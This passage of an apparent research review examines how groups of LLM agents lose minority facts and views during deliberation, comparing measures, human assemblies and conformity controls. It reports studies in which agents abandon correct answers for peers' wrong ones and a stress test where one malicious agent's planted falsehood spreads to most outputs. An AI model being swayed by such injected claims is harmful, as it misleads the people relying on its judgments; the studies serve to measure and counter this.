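Specific facts were somewhat more likely to disappear than general ones. On a scale from 1 (a fine detail) to 5 (a highly compressed statement), GPT-5 rated the surviving facts 2.73 on average and the lost ones 2.33. This would harm any position that depends on an exception, such as an objection to a rule that seems fair until one learns the circumstances.

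### The pull of the base model's view

Stance entropy fell from round to round in GPT-4.1's discussions of both ethics and news, and it ended far below the level in real online discussions. The comparison with people is uneven, partly because Wan and colleagues selected ethics cases on which human verdicts were divided, so human entropy on those cases was bound to be high. Forum commenters also don't have to read the other comments and rewrite their own three times, as the GPT-4.1 agents did.

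Falling entropy also doesn't show which side won. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) reports this for questions with labelled answers. Among groups of three that began split two to one and became unanimous after debate, 73% to 83% ended on the initial majority's answer, depending on the model. The rest, roughly a fifth, ended on a different answer, so a lone agent sometimes prevails. After twelve rounds, 94% to 99% of the groups that started divided were unanimous, compared with about 36% when agents reflected instead of debating.

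Wan and colleagues suspected that groups drift towards the answer the underlying model tends to give on its own. They gave the model the full background and the question, asked for a yes or no, and compared its answer with the group's majority answer. The two matched in 72% to 76% of cases for GPT-4.1, 66% to 73% for Qwen 3.5 and 59% to 71% for Gemini 3, depending on the network and the type of case.

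This test can't separate the model's prior leaning from good use of evidence, because the answer used as the prior comes from a model that has read everything. A group that pooled its facts perfectly would match that answer too. But the groups lost facts, which makes perfect pooling unlikely, and GPT-4.1, which kept the fewest facts, had the highest match rates. Both observations make prior leaning the more likely explanation. Asking the model the question without the background would test this directly.

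The percentages also make the match look closer than it is. Wan and colleagues report a Brier score, which here is the average squared difference between the model's answer (coded as 0 or 1) and the share of agents that say yes. Lower is better, and a group that split evenly on every question would score 0.25. The groups scored between 0.179 and 0.289, and fully connected Qwen 3.5 groups scored worse than 0.25 on both types of case.

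Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, looked for such a pull in the course of the discussion itself. Three agents in a ring gave probabilities for possible diagnoses of a patient, and each read one neighbour's answer before revising its own. If agents only averaged their opinions, none could ever become more confident in a diagnosis than the most confident agent had been at the start. Some did, so Pokharel and Dantu added a hidden anchor to the update rule:

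xᵢ(k+1) = xᵢ(k) + α[xⱼ(k) − xᵢ(k)] + βᵢ[bᵢ − xᵢ(k)]

xᵢ(k) is agent i's opinion in round k, and xⱼ(k) is its neighbour's. The α term moves the agent towards its neighbour, and the βᵢ term moves it towards its anchor bᵢ. The agent never states this anchor, so the researchers infer it from how the agent's opinions change. They tested whether an anchor fitted to some runs could predict another run. For Llama-3.1-70B, the rule with an anchor explained 44% of the variation in opinion changes between rounds, against about 5% for rules without one. For Qwen3-32B it did no better than the simpler rules, and for gpt-oss-20b the anchor made predictions worse. The pull towards an anchor differs between models, and because the ten cases were medical, it may reflect knowledge of the right diagnosis more than any preference.

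An agent in DelibTrace has little to help it resist such a pull. Its assigned stance appears only in the prompt for the opening post. Human checkers found that the posts expressed the assigned stance 98% of the time, so the positions were present at the start. But the agents are given no principle to support them, and an agent told to answer "yes" has to find its own reasons.

Agent 6 argued from empathy and support between partners. By the third round it wrote that the author's choice "isn't wrong", which Wan and colleagues describe as a reversal of stance that probably followed from the loss of facts. In the same paragraph, the agent still preferred one last, clearly worded reminder as a gesture of support, and it explained its change by saying that after so many reminders the author is entitled to step back. The agent's position changed and four of the six facts disappeared, but the value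 it had argued from remained. Neither stance entropy nor fact retention could detect that the value remained.

### What the lost facts did to judgments

To test whether the loss matters, Wan and colleagues had GPT-5 compare the facts that at least one agent still mentioned with the full set, and judge whether the surviving facts would seriously mislead a reader. GPT-5 judged them misleading in 31.0% of ethics cases after the first round and 64.5% after the third. On news, the figure rose from 33.9% to 58.4%. Accounts tended to be more misleading when fewer facts survived, but the correlations were modest (−0.26 and −0.31), so which facts are missing also matters a good deal.

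The facts that every agent mentioned were misleading in about 90% of news cases and 97% of ethics cases. These rates hardly changed from round to round. We can learn little about discussion from them, because the agents started with different facts by design and must have had very few in common before any of them had read anything.

A second experiment used ethics cases on which almost everyone agreed and which a single model judged correctly when given the full background. After discussion, a majority of the agents gave the wrong verdict in 19.2% of these cases. Wan and colleagues take this as evidence that missing facts make judgments worse. But if they assigned stances as in the main experiment, some agents were told at the start to defend the wrong verdict, and those instructions could have caused errors even if the agents had all the facts. A run with assigned stances in which every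 agent had all the facts would show how many of the errors were due to missing facts.

In a stress test on news with GPT-4.1, one malicious agent received a plausible falsehood in place of facts and a stance opposite to that of all the others. In fully connected groups, the falsehood reached 58.9% of the final outputs, and in the most extreme condition, 82.4% of the normal agents moved towards the malicious agent's stance. GPT-4.1 had recognised every falsehood when it had the full article and was explicitly asked to check, but nobody asked the debating agents to do so. A single dissenting agent can thus move a group with striking new claims, which is worrying if the claims are invented. Only 19.3% of critical facts survived, compared with a reported 46.5% without the malicious agent. However, 46.5% matches the main result for ethics, while the main result for news is 32.2%, so the malicious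 agent probably reduced survival by about 13 percentage points, not 27.

### What reduced the loss

The largest improvements came from not exchanging messages at all and from choosing another model:

| Change | Cases | Critical facts left before the change | After it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 agents rewrite alone instead of discussing | News | 32.2% | 80.8% |
| GPT-4.1 agents read everybody instead of forming a chain | Ethics | 36.0% | 46.5% |
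| The same | News | 27.3% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and GPT-3.5 Turbo replace GPT-4.1 alone | News | 32.2% | 35.7% |
| GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 replace GPT-4.1 alone | News | 32.2% | 59.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 alone replaces GPT-4.1 alone | News | 32.2% | 71.5% |

Wan and colleagues conclude that mixing model families slows the loss of facts, but most of the improvement comes from adding two models that keep more facts anyway. In fully connected groups, the three models keep an average of 56.2% of facts when each is used alone. The mixture gains less than four points over that average and does worse than either Gemini 3 or Qwen 3.5 alone.

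When the agents' personalities were varied, those told to prioritise their original viewpoint stayed much more divided than those given the default or an open-minded instruction, but fact retention barely changed. A minority of stubborn agents could therefore keep its position to the end and still lose most of the evidence for it. A measure based only on stances would count that minority's view as fully preserved.

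Wan and colleagues suggest that future systems use shared ledgers of evidence and checks before a group settles on an answer. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) describes similar protocols, in which members may forward only the facts they were given or every member's facts stay attached to the discussion. Passing on facts and not just conclusions can help a great deal. In Chu and Shen (2026), *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, one agent knew what a customer had ordered and another knew the product's specifications. When the agents reported only how likely they thought a match was, the best way of combining their reports gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases. When they passed on the specifications, the models got all 60 right.

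But a fact can reach an agent without being used. Chu and Shen also gave Qwen3.5-27B a complete table of 1,024 entries and asked it to look up one. It succeeded in 22 of 25 cases with a tight limit on reasoning and in all 25 with a looser one. A ledger that copied every fact into every round would raise DelibTrace's system retention to 1.00 even if no agent used the minority's evidence. To check whether agents used a fact, an experimenter could remove it from the ledger, run the discussion again and see whether any agent's stance or reasoning changed.

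## Groups of language models compared with groups of people

Human groups also converge when they talk, so a fall in disagreement among agents doesn't by itself show that anything went wrong. Researchers need to know how much disagreement people lose in a similar discussion. Citizens' assemblies are a closer match than the online discussions that Wan and colleagues used. Their members are usually selected at random and discuss one policy question with a facilitator, often for several days. Many assemblies survey their members before and after the discussion.

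*Can LLMs deliberate?* (Maurice Flechtner, 2026) presents DelibSim, a simulation that puts agents through a short version of this procedure. Five agents discuss a topic for two rounds, speaking in random order and reading the whole transcript so far. The 12 topics come from real assemblies with matching survey data, ranging from climate policy to a bridge in Fremantle, Australia. The 11 model configurations include GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2, and two groups that mix model families.

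Every agent fills in the assembly's survey twice. In a third of the runs, nothing happens between the two surveys, as a no-peer control. In another third, the agents get only an instruction to deliberate. In the rest, they get a "normative" prompt with added instructions to give reasons, engage with others' arguments and avoid premature consensus. With five repetitions, this makes 1,980 runs, of which 1,320 contain a discussion. *The Deliberative Deficit*, a later paper by Flechtner, interprets these runs and adds a pilot with assigned viewpoints.

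### AQuA scores one contribution at a time

The first measure, *AQuA* (Behrendt, Wagner and colleagues, 2024), rates the quality of each contribution to a discussion. It uses 20 small add-ons to a language model, each trained to score one feature of a comment from 0 to 3. The overall score is a rescaled weighted sum of these scores. Each feature's weight is the correlation between trained coders' ratings of that feature and crowdworkers' judgments of whether the same comments enriched the discussion.

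| Feature of the comment | Weight | Change in the sum if the feature goes from 0 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposes a solution | 0.395 | +1.19 |
| Justifies a statement | 0.290 | +0.87 |
| Refers to what other comments say | −0.028 | −0.09 |
| States a subjective opinion | −0.111 | −0.33 |
| Is sarcastic | −0.152 | −0.46 |

An agent that writes "I still favour deregulation, and your point about rents doesn't change that" could score lower than one that drops its opinion and proposes a joint plan. The score is a sum that doesn't depend on who holds which position, so a minority position could disappear from a discussion without lowering it.

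The model groups averaged 2.94 and the human reference 2.98. The difference is small and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052 after correction), though this doesn't prove that the two are equal. The human speeches come from Europolis, a 2009 deliberative poll on migration. *“Benchmarking” Deliberative Quality across Sites*, by Bächtiger and Lindell, uses a best-practice case as a benchmark because the field has no agreed threshold for good deliberation. Europolis may be such a case, which would mean that the agents scored about as high as an unusually good human discussion.

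The model scores also varied much less, with a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.13 against 0.43 for people. This may be an artefact of averaging. If each of the 910 human scores is for a single speech, while each model score averages the ten contributions of a session, averaging alone would reduce a standard deviation of 0.43 to about 0.14.

### The Deliberative Reason Index compares reasons with rankings

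The second measure comes from political science. Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2024), in *How Deliberation Happens*, applied it to 19 forums. Participants first rate 20 to 40 statements about the issue, called considerations, which cover values as well as beliefs about facts. They then rank a handful of policies, called preferences, which are positions in the sense used so far. The calculation has three steps:

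1. For each pair of participants, correlate their ratings of the considerations. The result is 1 if they order the statements identically and −1 if they order them in reverse.
2. Do the same for their rankings of the policies.
3. Take the absolute difference between the two correlations, average it over all pairs, double it and subtract it from 1.

As a formula, in the version that *The Deliberative Deficit* uses:

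DRI = 1 − (2/nₚ) Σ |ρ(Cᵢ, Cⱼ) − ρ(Pᵢ, Pⱼ)|

Here Cᵢ and Pᵢ are participant i's considerations and preferences, ρ is the rank correlation, and nₚ is the number of pairs. The index is 1 if every pair agrees about policies exactly as much as about considerations. The paper gives its range as −1 to 1, though by this formula two people who agree on every consideration and rank the policies in reverse order would score −3.

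Suppose agents A and B rank rent control first, public housing second and deregulation last, while agent C ranks them in reverse. A and B rate the considerations similarly (a correlation of 0.8), but C's ratings are uncorrelated with theirs (0.0). The table shows three ways a discussion might end. Each cell gives the correlation for considerations, then the correlation for preferences.

| | A with B | C with A, and C with B | DRI | Stance entropy of first choices |
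|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the discussion | 0.8 / 1.0 | 0.0 / −1.0 | −0.47 | 0.918 bits |
| C keeps its ranking, and the reasons for it become clear | 0.8 / 1.0 | −0.7 / −1.0 | 0.47 | 0.918 bits |
| C adopts the others' ranking but not their reasons | 0.8 / 1.0 | 0.0 / 1.0 | −0.47 | 0 |
| C adopts both | 0.8 / 1.0 | 0.8 / 1.0 | 0.60 | 0 |

In the first ending, nobody changes a ranking. The agents only learn that C values quick results highly while the others value secure tenancies, and the index rises by almost a full point. In the second, C gives in and the index doesn't move. A count of agreement would show no progress in the first ending and no difference between the second and third. The index is therefore better suited to minority positions, because it doesn't fall when a minority holds its position or rise when the majority merely pressures it into giving in.

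People's index scores can rise a good deal when they deliberate. The score for twelve members of a citizens' jury in Queensland rose from −0.07 to 0.49 after they discussed a road through the Daintree rainforest. Beforehand, they had agreed fairly well on the considerations but not on what to do with the road. Niemeyer and colleagues blame this mismatch on the political campaigns around the road, which had split people into camps.

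But the index doesn't measure whether a minority view survived. The third ending has the highest score in the table whether C was persuaded or just copied the others' ratings and ranking. Niemeyer and colleagues concede that conformity on both ratings and rankings would raise the index, but they think it unlikely to explain their results, because participants answered in private and many pairs who still disagreed had become more consistent. A forum on climate change is a harder case. The firmest sceptics left once they saw that their views would not prevail, and the group's measured reasoning improved after they had gone.

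### Small gains, and none on the hardest topics

With the normative prompt, the model groups' index rose by 0.029 more than in the runs without discussion, while the human assemblies' index rose by 0.099. The normative prompt's effect is statistically significant when all topics are pooled (p = 0.005), but an interval that allows for the small number of topics includes zero (−0.004 to 0.076), and the effects on individual topics aren't significant after correction for multiple tests. The bare instruction had a smaller effect that could be zero.

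Results varied widely around this average. The models improved most on the Fremantle bridge, by about 0.24, and got worse on Swiss healthcare reform and on a policy towards begging in Uppsala. *The Deliberative Deficit* concludes that deliberation among models works on practical questions and fails where values are at stake. This conclusion is tentative because there were only 12 topics, but the human results make it more plausible. Niemeyer and colleagues report a gain of 0.13 for the people in Fremantle, and of 0.19 and 0.24 for two groups in Uppsala. Deliberation can therefore improve results on the Uppsala question, and people gained more on it than on the bridge.

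These human figures are before-and-after changes without a control subtracted. In Uppsala, a control group that only filled in the survey twice fell by 0.12, so scores can change somewhat without any discussion. The models' gains do have their control subtracted, so the sizes can be compared only roughly.

### Diversity among near-copies

DelibSim measures a group's diversity as the average distance between all pairs of members. It turns each member's ratings and rankings into one list of standardised numbers, and the distance between two members is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their lists.

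| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.78 | 17.57 | −1.21 |
| Models, normative prompt | 6.51 | 6.77 | +0.26 |
| Models, bare instruction | 6.56 | 6.93 | +0.37 |

Model groups thus began with about a third of the human diversity. They then drifted slightly apart, while people moved closer together.

The one-to-three ratio depends on how the survey items were scaled. If each item had been scaled to the spread of the human answers, the average distance between people on a 50-item survey could hardly exceed 10. A figure of 18.8 implies some other scale, perhaps one based partly on the models' answers. In that case, items on which the models barely differ would count heavily, making people look further apart.

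A more basic problem with the models' 6.5 is that in nine of the eleven configurations, all five agents run on one model. Before the discussion they receive the same survey with nothing to tell them apart, and Flechtner set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero. Most of the distance between these agents must therefore be incidental variation in their answers. They are closer to one respondent filling in the survey five times than to five residents, so there is no minority position among them to lose. The direction of change is also less informative than it seems, because agents that start out nearly identical have little room to converge, and small random changes will tend to push them apart.

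For the same reason, these runs cannot show whether discussion erodes minority views, but they do show that a group of agents without assigned viewpoints cannot replace an assembly, however well its members argue. *The Deliberative Deficit* reports that the agents in the transcripts rarely defended incompatible positions, and that when they seemed to differ, they were usually developing different parts of the same position.

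### Viewpoints taken from real participants

Flechtner's pilot addresses this problem. For three of the topics, he sorted the human participants into five clusters by their ratings of the considerations. A language model described each cluster's outlook in a few sentences, without demographic details, and a second model had to recover most of the defining considerations from the description. Each of the five agents then received one description and an instruction to adopt that viewpoint consistently. He ran 60 such deliberations, with two models.

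Starting diversity rose from about 7.5 to 27.7, well above the human figure of 18.8. One reason is that each cluster got one agent, regardless of its size. On the future of energy, the clusters contained 14, 10, 2, 2 and 1 people, so one participant's outlook counted as much as that of fourteen. The descriptions also emphasize whatever set a cluster apart. A group of agents built this way exaggerates the differences between people and gives minorities more weight than they had among the human participants.

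| Change during the discussion | Agents with viewpoints | People |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on considerations | +0.066 | +0.077 |
| Agreement on preferences | −0.008 | +0.104 |
| DRI | −0.058 | +0.099 |

(Only the first of the three changes among the agents is statistically significant.)

When the agents started with something to disagree about, they converged on considerations almost as much as people did, so their moving apart in the main runs was probably due in part to starting so close together. But their policy rankings stayed as far apart as before. Someone counting only positions would conclude that every minority survived, even though the values and beliefs behind those positions had become more alike. The usual worry is the reverse, that an agent gives up its position but keeps its value.

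*The Deliberative Deficit* interprets the result as agents adjusting their considerations to fit their preferences, but that should have raised the index, which fell slightly if it changed at all. It seems more likely that the agents kept to the policies their descriptions implied and became more agreeable about everything else. Each description rests on only five considerations, so an agent could change its position on the others without departing from its role.

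### Agents from different countries

In *Beyond Alignment*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents nationalities instead. They told an agent, for example, to answer 223 questions from the World Values Survey as a typical respondent from Brazil would. An agent's alignment, or cultural fidelity, is how close its answers are to the most common answers in its assigned country. The group's diversity is the average distance between its agents' answers, on a scale from 0 to 100.

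The most common answers in Brazil, China, Mexico, Nigeria and New Zealand are 44.1 points apart on average. When each of 18 models played all five countries, diversity ranged from 20.4 for Qwen2.5-32B to 36.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models were not generally better, and GPT-5.4 reached only 25.1. Fidelity and diversity were almost unrelated across models (correlation −0.12). Xu and colleagues also tried all of the nearly 1.9 million ways to assign the 18 models to the five countries. The most diverse mixture beat the most diverse single model by just 1.65 points.

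Each agent then saw the others' answers before answering again. Diversity fell in all six systems tested, by 1.27 points on average, while fidelity generally rose a little. Both can happen at once. For example, if an agent for Nigeria answers 10 where most Nigerians say 8, and the agent for New Zealand answers 3, moving from 10 to 8 brings the Nigerian agent closer to both its country and the other agent. In further rounds, some systems lost more diversity and none recovered it, while fidelity did not steadily rise or fall.

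The loss of diversity is small compared with the noise in the answers. When all five agents were Chinese, and so had no cultural differences, diversity was still between 4.6 and 15.2, depending on the model. Seeing other answers may only make an agent's own answers less erratic, which would raise fidelity and lower diversity. In a group with a diversity of 28 and a noise level of 10, halving the noise would lower diversity by about 1.4 points, as much as the reported loss. Xu and colleagues had no condition in which agents answered again without seeing the others' answers, so their result doesn't show whether any agents moved away from their culture's values.

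Groups of agents from three recent models also became more homogeneous relative to the human reference as they grew from 2 countries to 19. Group pressure did not cause this, because the agents never interacted. Part of the change may come from the method, which selects the most diverse set of countries at each size. With two agents, it can select the pair of countries that a model happens to contrast most sharply, but with 19 it has to include every country.

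### Whether people are the right standard

The human reference in *Beyond Alignment* keeps only the most common answer from each country. If 55% of Mexicans give one answer and 45% another, the reference includes only the first, and an agent that faithfully represented the 45% would count as misaligned. The reference can show whether differences between countries survive, but not whether dissent within a country does.

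Assemblies keep individual answers, but they are not neutral either. *Deliberative democracy*, a page hosted by Tufts University, lists the objection that deliberating with powerful people generally suppresses marginalised people's voices. If that happened in some of the 12 assemblies, part of the human convergence is a loss of minority views, and agents that converged equally would have reproduced it. A human baseline is well suited to judging whether a simulation behaves like a group of people, but it would be a poor target for a system that speaks for absent people, because the system could meet it by silencing them as often as real groups do. *The Deliberative Deficit* extends this concern with substance to the Habermas Machine, which drafts consensus statements for human groups, because people can rate a statement highly without understanding one another.

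The human data also have gaps. All 19 forums that Niemeyer and colleagues studied were in Western countries. Most lasted three or four days, with balanced information and a facilitator, whereas the agents had two rounds and no briefing. The groups that did best had also worked out their own rules for discussion at the start, which no agents did. The surveys also miss many participants. In Fremantle, the analysis covers 41 of the 165 people who took part. If people who felt overruled were less likely to fill in the second survey, the human figures understate how much dissent remained at the end.

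## Changes that no argument caused: re-asking, noise and chance

An agent that leaves the minority during a discussion might have left it without the discussion. When Gemini judged the Reddit disputes again on its own, under a slightly different prompt, it repeated its first verdict only about half the time. Asking an agent again on its own, called the no-peer control, measures this instability. Chance can also make a whole group unanimous, even if no agent ever gives another a reason.

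### The same agent, asked again in three ways

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, built an experiment around such a control. Five GPT-4o agents separately answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam with subjects from law to physics. They disagreed on 1,040 questions with complete records, which gave 5,200 agent-question pairs. For each pair, the agent answered the question again in three separate calls. All three prompts repeated the question, gave the agent's first answer and asked it to reconsider. The second also showed the other four agents' answers, and the third added their reasoning. None included the agent's own earlier reasoning.

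Hao and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPQA-Diamond, a smaller set of difficult science questions:

| What the agent saw | Changed its first answer, MMLU-Pro | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Only its own first answer | 36.98% | 39.24% |
| Peers' answers as well | 46.85% | 46.48% |
| Peers' answers and reasoning | 50.56% | 51.05% |

Seeing peers' answers raised the rate of changed answers by only 7 to 10 points, and reading their reasoning raised it by about another 4. Without the first row, a reader would wrongly attribute changes in almost half the answers to peers.

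These averages don't identify which changes the peers caused, so Hao and colleagues also compared the three calls for each pair. They define strict conformity as keeping an answer when re-asked alone but switching to one of the peers' answers after seeing them.

| Pattern across the three calls, MMLU-Pro | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Changed when re-asked alone | 1,923 | 37.0% |
| Strict conformity | 960 | 18.5% |
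| Adopted a peer's answer only after reading the reasoning | 487 | 9.4% |
| Other changes | 143 | 2.8% |
| Never changed | 1,687 | 32.4% |

Agents changed their answers in 2,436 cases after seeing their peers' answers. In 55.1% of these cases, the agent had also changed its answer when alone. In another 5.5%, an agent that was stable alone switched to an answer that none of its peers had given. Only the remaining 39.4%, or 960 cases, met the strict definition of conformity. The strict-conformity rate leaves out the agents that changed alone, so it is 960 out of 3,277, or 29.3%.

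Agents in a minority of one were much more likely to abandon a correct answer. In 98 cases, an agent had the right answer, kept it when re-asked alone, and had no peer who agreed with it. It adopted a peer's wrong answer 68.4% of the time after seeing its peers' answers and 95.9% of the time after reading their reasoning. When three of the four peers shared its correct answer, the rates were 6.3% and 6.5%.

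### How the instruction and the model change the rate

The no-peer rate depends heavily on how the experimenter asks again. Hao and colleagues asked GPT-4o all 198 GPQA-Diamond questions three times with identical prompts, and 22.4% of the pairs of answers differed even at temperature zero. When they then showed the model its first answer and asked it to answer again, it changed 8.8% of its answers. When they asked it to "reconsider" instead, it changed 16.7%.

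Seeing its earlier answer makes the model more likely to repeat it, while the word "reconsider" nearly doubles how often it changes its answer. A control is informative only if its wording matches the prompt that shows the peers' answers, as it did in the main experiment. All these rates are well below the 39.24% in the first table because that figure covers only the questions on which the five agents disagreed. Copies of one model disagree mostly where the model is unsure, so a test on contested questions should have more noise than a test on ordinary ones.

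The differences between models are larger still:

| Model, on MMLU-Pro | Changed when re-asked alone | Strict-conformity rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 11.9% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o | 37.0% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-Plus | 74.1% | 38.7% |

The strict rates for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-Plus were calculated from the published counts. Each model was re-asked only the questions on which its own copies had disagreed, so the rows cover different questions. Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1% of its answers when re-asked alone but only 47.8% after seeing its peers' answers, so subtracting the first rate from the second would give a negative peer effect. Hao and colleagues suggest that seeing the peers' answers made a very unstable model's answers vary less, while still moving some of its stable answers towards the peers' answers.

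### What one control call leaves in

The strict definition excludes agents that changed their answer in the control call, but it doesn't remove noise. Suppose that every call has a 20% chance of changing an agent's answer and that peers have no influence. Of 1,000 agents, 200 change in the control and 800 look stable. When those 800 see their peers' answers, 160 of them change. On a yes-or-no question, each agent that changes necessarily switches to the other side's answer. The experimenter would therefore report a strict-conformity rate of 20% even though no agent had conformed.

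By Hao and colleagues' counts, agents that changed their answer alone also changed it in 70% of cases after seeing their peers' answers, compared with 33% for agents that were stable alone. The control call therefore separated less stable pairs from more stable ones, but keeping an answer once is weak evidence that it is firm. Hao and colleagues took 145 cases in which an agent had kept a correct answer both alone and after seeing a peer's wrong one, and tested them again with new calls and somewhat different prompts. The agent chose the peer's wrong answer 45.5% of the time.

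Random changes are also especially likely to favour the majority when all agents run on one model. If four copies of GPT-4o give one answer and the fifth gives another, the fifth's answer is probably one the model seldom gives. On a later call, the fifth will tend to give the model's usual answer, which is also the majority's. This looks like conformity, and it could account for part of the 68.4% among lone agents.

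Hao and colleagues acknowledge that a single control call may miss real adoption when answers are random. The opposite error, counting random changes as conformity, matters more for a claim that a minority gave way to its peers. A second control call would estimate how often this error occurs. If 10% of the agents that were stable in the first control change in the second, about 10 points of the apparent conformity rate can be explained without peer influence.

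Experimenters can also avoid much of the sampling noise by reading the probabilities that a model assigns to each answer. *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (2025) did this in conversations between two agents on topics such as climate change and the effects of social media. After each exchange, the experimenters asked both agents for their opinion on a five-point scale and calculated the average answer from the probabilities. They asked about each statement and its negation, and left the question out of the agents' later context so that the measurement could not affect the conversation.

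### Messages that contain no argument

An agent that changes its answer after reading a message may not be responding to the argument in it. To test this, Hao and colleagues gave a model a question, a correct answer labelled as its own, and one peer's wrong answer. The wrong answer came alone, with a claim that it was correct, with generic text, or with a plausible but false explanation. The generic text resembled reasoning, for example by saying that the answer fits the context of the question, but it did nothing to solve the problem.

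| What came with the peer's wrong answer | GPT-4o adopted it | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| A claim that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| Generic text | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| A plausible false explanation | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

GPT-4o adopted the peer's wrong answer more often when it came with generic text that looked like reasoning than when the peer made only a bare claim, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so less often. All three models were most likely to adopt the wrong answer when the explanation addressed the question. The rates are high partly because Hao and colleagues chose cases in which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead. The generic text was about 130 tokens longer than the bare claim, so length could explain some of the difference.

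Two other controls help narrow down the cause. *The Cost of Consensus* replaced the peers' messages with reasoning about unrelated problems to test whether a longer prompt alone can change answers. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) kept the suggested answer in the prompt but removed the peer who suggested it, and concluded that most conformity does not require that peer. If so, a minority agent that switches may be responding to an answer it has just read, and the number of agents who hold that answer may matter less than it seems.

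### Repeated answers on questions of value

Every question in Hao and colleagues' experiment has a correct answer, including the philosophy questions. No published study appears to have run the same three calls on questions of value, so the closest evidence comes from studies that repeat moral questions without showing the model any peers' answers.

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had models judge disputes from the same Reddit forum three times each. A model's verdicts varied in 4% to 13% of cases, mostly on morally ambiguous disputes. Retelling a dispute from another person's point of view, with the content unchanged, altered 24.3% of verdicts. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) sent identical yes-or-no questions to three models days or weeks apart. Claude Haiku changed 2.5% of its answers, Claude Sonnet 4.5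 changed 1.2%, and a model called Luna changed 14.4%.

These rates are much lower than Hao and colleagues' 37%, but the models received the same prompt again without being asked to reconsider. Hao and colleagues asked their agents to reconsider, and kept only the questions on which the agents had disagreed. A debate about values would also ask agents to reconsider questions on which they disagree, so its noise could be well above 13%.

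Other studies compare agents that discuss a question with agents that answer alone. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) had models rate how acceptable it is to break a moral duty for the greater good, either alone or in discussions among two or three agents. Groups put more weight on overall welfare. This comparison can show that discussion affects the average rating, but not which agents it changed, because that would require each agent to answer again without discussion.

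*Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (2026) found that interaction affected answers on a topic nobody had discussed. Groups of identical agents received briefs about a community grant or about workers changing jobs, and some groups interacted for 30 rounds. The agents also filled in a short personality questionnaire. Agents that had interacted shifted their answers by about 0.18 points more per personality trait than agents that had only read the briefs, and this difference was nearly the same in both scenarios. An argument about grants is unlikely to change how an agent describes its personality, so some of the change must come from the interaction itself.

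Experiments on people need the same control. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026), 2,159 people each judged two dilemmas and later judged them again. Judgments weakened in 5.3% of cases when participants received no information about other people's views, and in 15.9% when they read how controversial the dilemma was. So about a third of the weakening in the second group would probably have happened anyway.

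### A worked example with 200 runs

A plain count and a controlled rate can differ greatly. In an invented example, an experiment collects 200 agent-runs, each of which follows one agent with an assigned minority value through one discussion. In 80 runs the agent never voices the value, which is the failure to instantiate that Atif and colleagues measured. The experimenter asks the agents in the other 120 runs again without showing them their peers' answers, and 30 change their position. Of the 90 that keep their position, 27 switch to the majority after seeing their peers' answers.

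| What the agent did | Runs | Ended with the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Never voiced the value | 80 | 80 |
| Voiced it, changed when re-asked alone | 30 | 18 |
| Voiced it, stable alone, switched after seeing peers | 27 | 27 |
| Voiced it, stable alone, kept its position | 63 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 125 |

A plain count would give 125 of 200 minority positions lost, or 62.5%. The controlled rate is 27 out of 90, or 30%. If 9 of the 90 stable agents changed their positions in a second control call, noise would explain about 10 points of that 30%, leaving an effect of about 20 points.

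The 30% excludes the 30 unstable agents, so it doesn't estimate the share of all 200 agents that peers moved. Peers may have influenced some of the 18 unstable agents that ended with the majority. The 30% also measures only changes in position, so the 27 agents that switched might still reason from the minority value.

### A minority of two under random copying

The remaining problem is chance at the group level. Suppose seven agents discuss housing, five for rent control and two for deregulation, and that arguments have no effect. At each step, a randomly chosen agent copies the position of another randomly chosen agent. This continues until all seven agree.

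Let k be the number of agents that favour deregulation. It rises by one if the listener favours rent control and the speaker favours deregulation, and it falls by one in the reverse case:

P(k rises) = (7 − k)/7 × k/6

P(k falls) = k/7 × (7 − k)/6

The two probabilities are equal whatever k is, so the expected value of k stays at its starting value of 2. At the end, k can only be 0 or 7. If deregulation wins with probability w, then 7w + 0 × (1 − w) = 2, so w = 2/7. The minority position therefore vanishes with probability 5/7, or about 71%. Reaching unanimity takes about 22 copying steps on average, roughly three per agent.

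In *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, Tanaka (2026) proves the general result that under pure copying, each option wins with a probability equal to its starting share. The proof relies on the martingale property that Choi and colleagues found in their idealised debates. Copying alone would eliminate a minority of two in a group of seven in 71% of debates, so a researcher who saw that rate would have no evidence that the majority had argued better or applied any pressure.

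By the same calculation, three agents who split two to one and then copy each other at random will settle on the majority's answer 67% of the time. If the majority won 75% of such debates, its advantage over chance would be only 8 percentage points.

### Memetic drift

Real agents don't simply copy, so Tanaka developed a more flexible model called Quantized Simplex Gossip. Each agent has a belief that assigns a probability to every option. At each step, a randomly chosen speaker draws one or more options from its own belief and sends them to a randomly chosen listener. The listener moves its belief part of the way towards the message:

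new belief = (1 − α) × old belief + α × message

The adaptation rate α measures how strongly one message affects the listener. If a listener gives rent control and deregulation 50% each and α is 0.2, hearing "deregulation" raises that option to 60%. The listener is then more likely to say "deregulation" when it speaks, and the next listener will treat that as further evidence. A random choice can spread this way until the whole group agrees. Tanaka calls this memetic drift, by analogy with genetic drift, in which a gene spreads by chance without any advantage.

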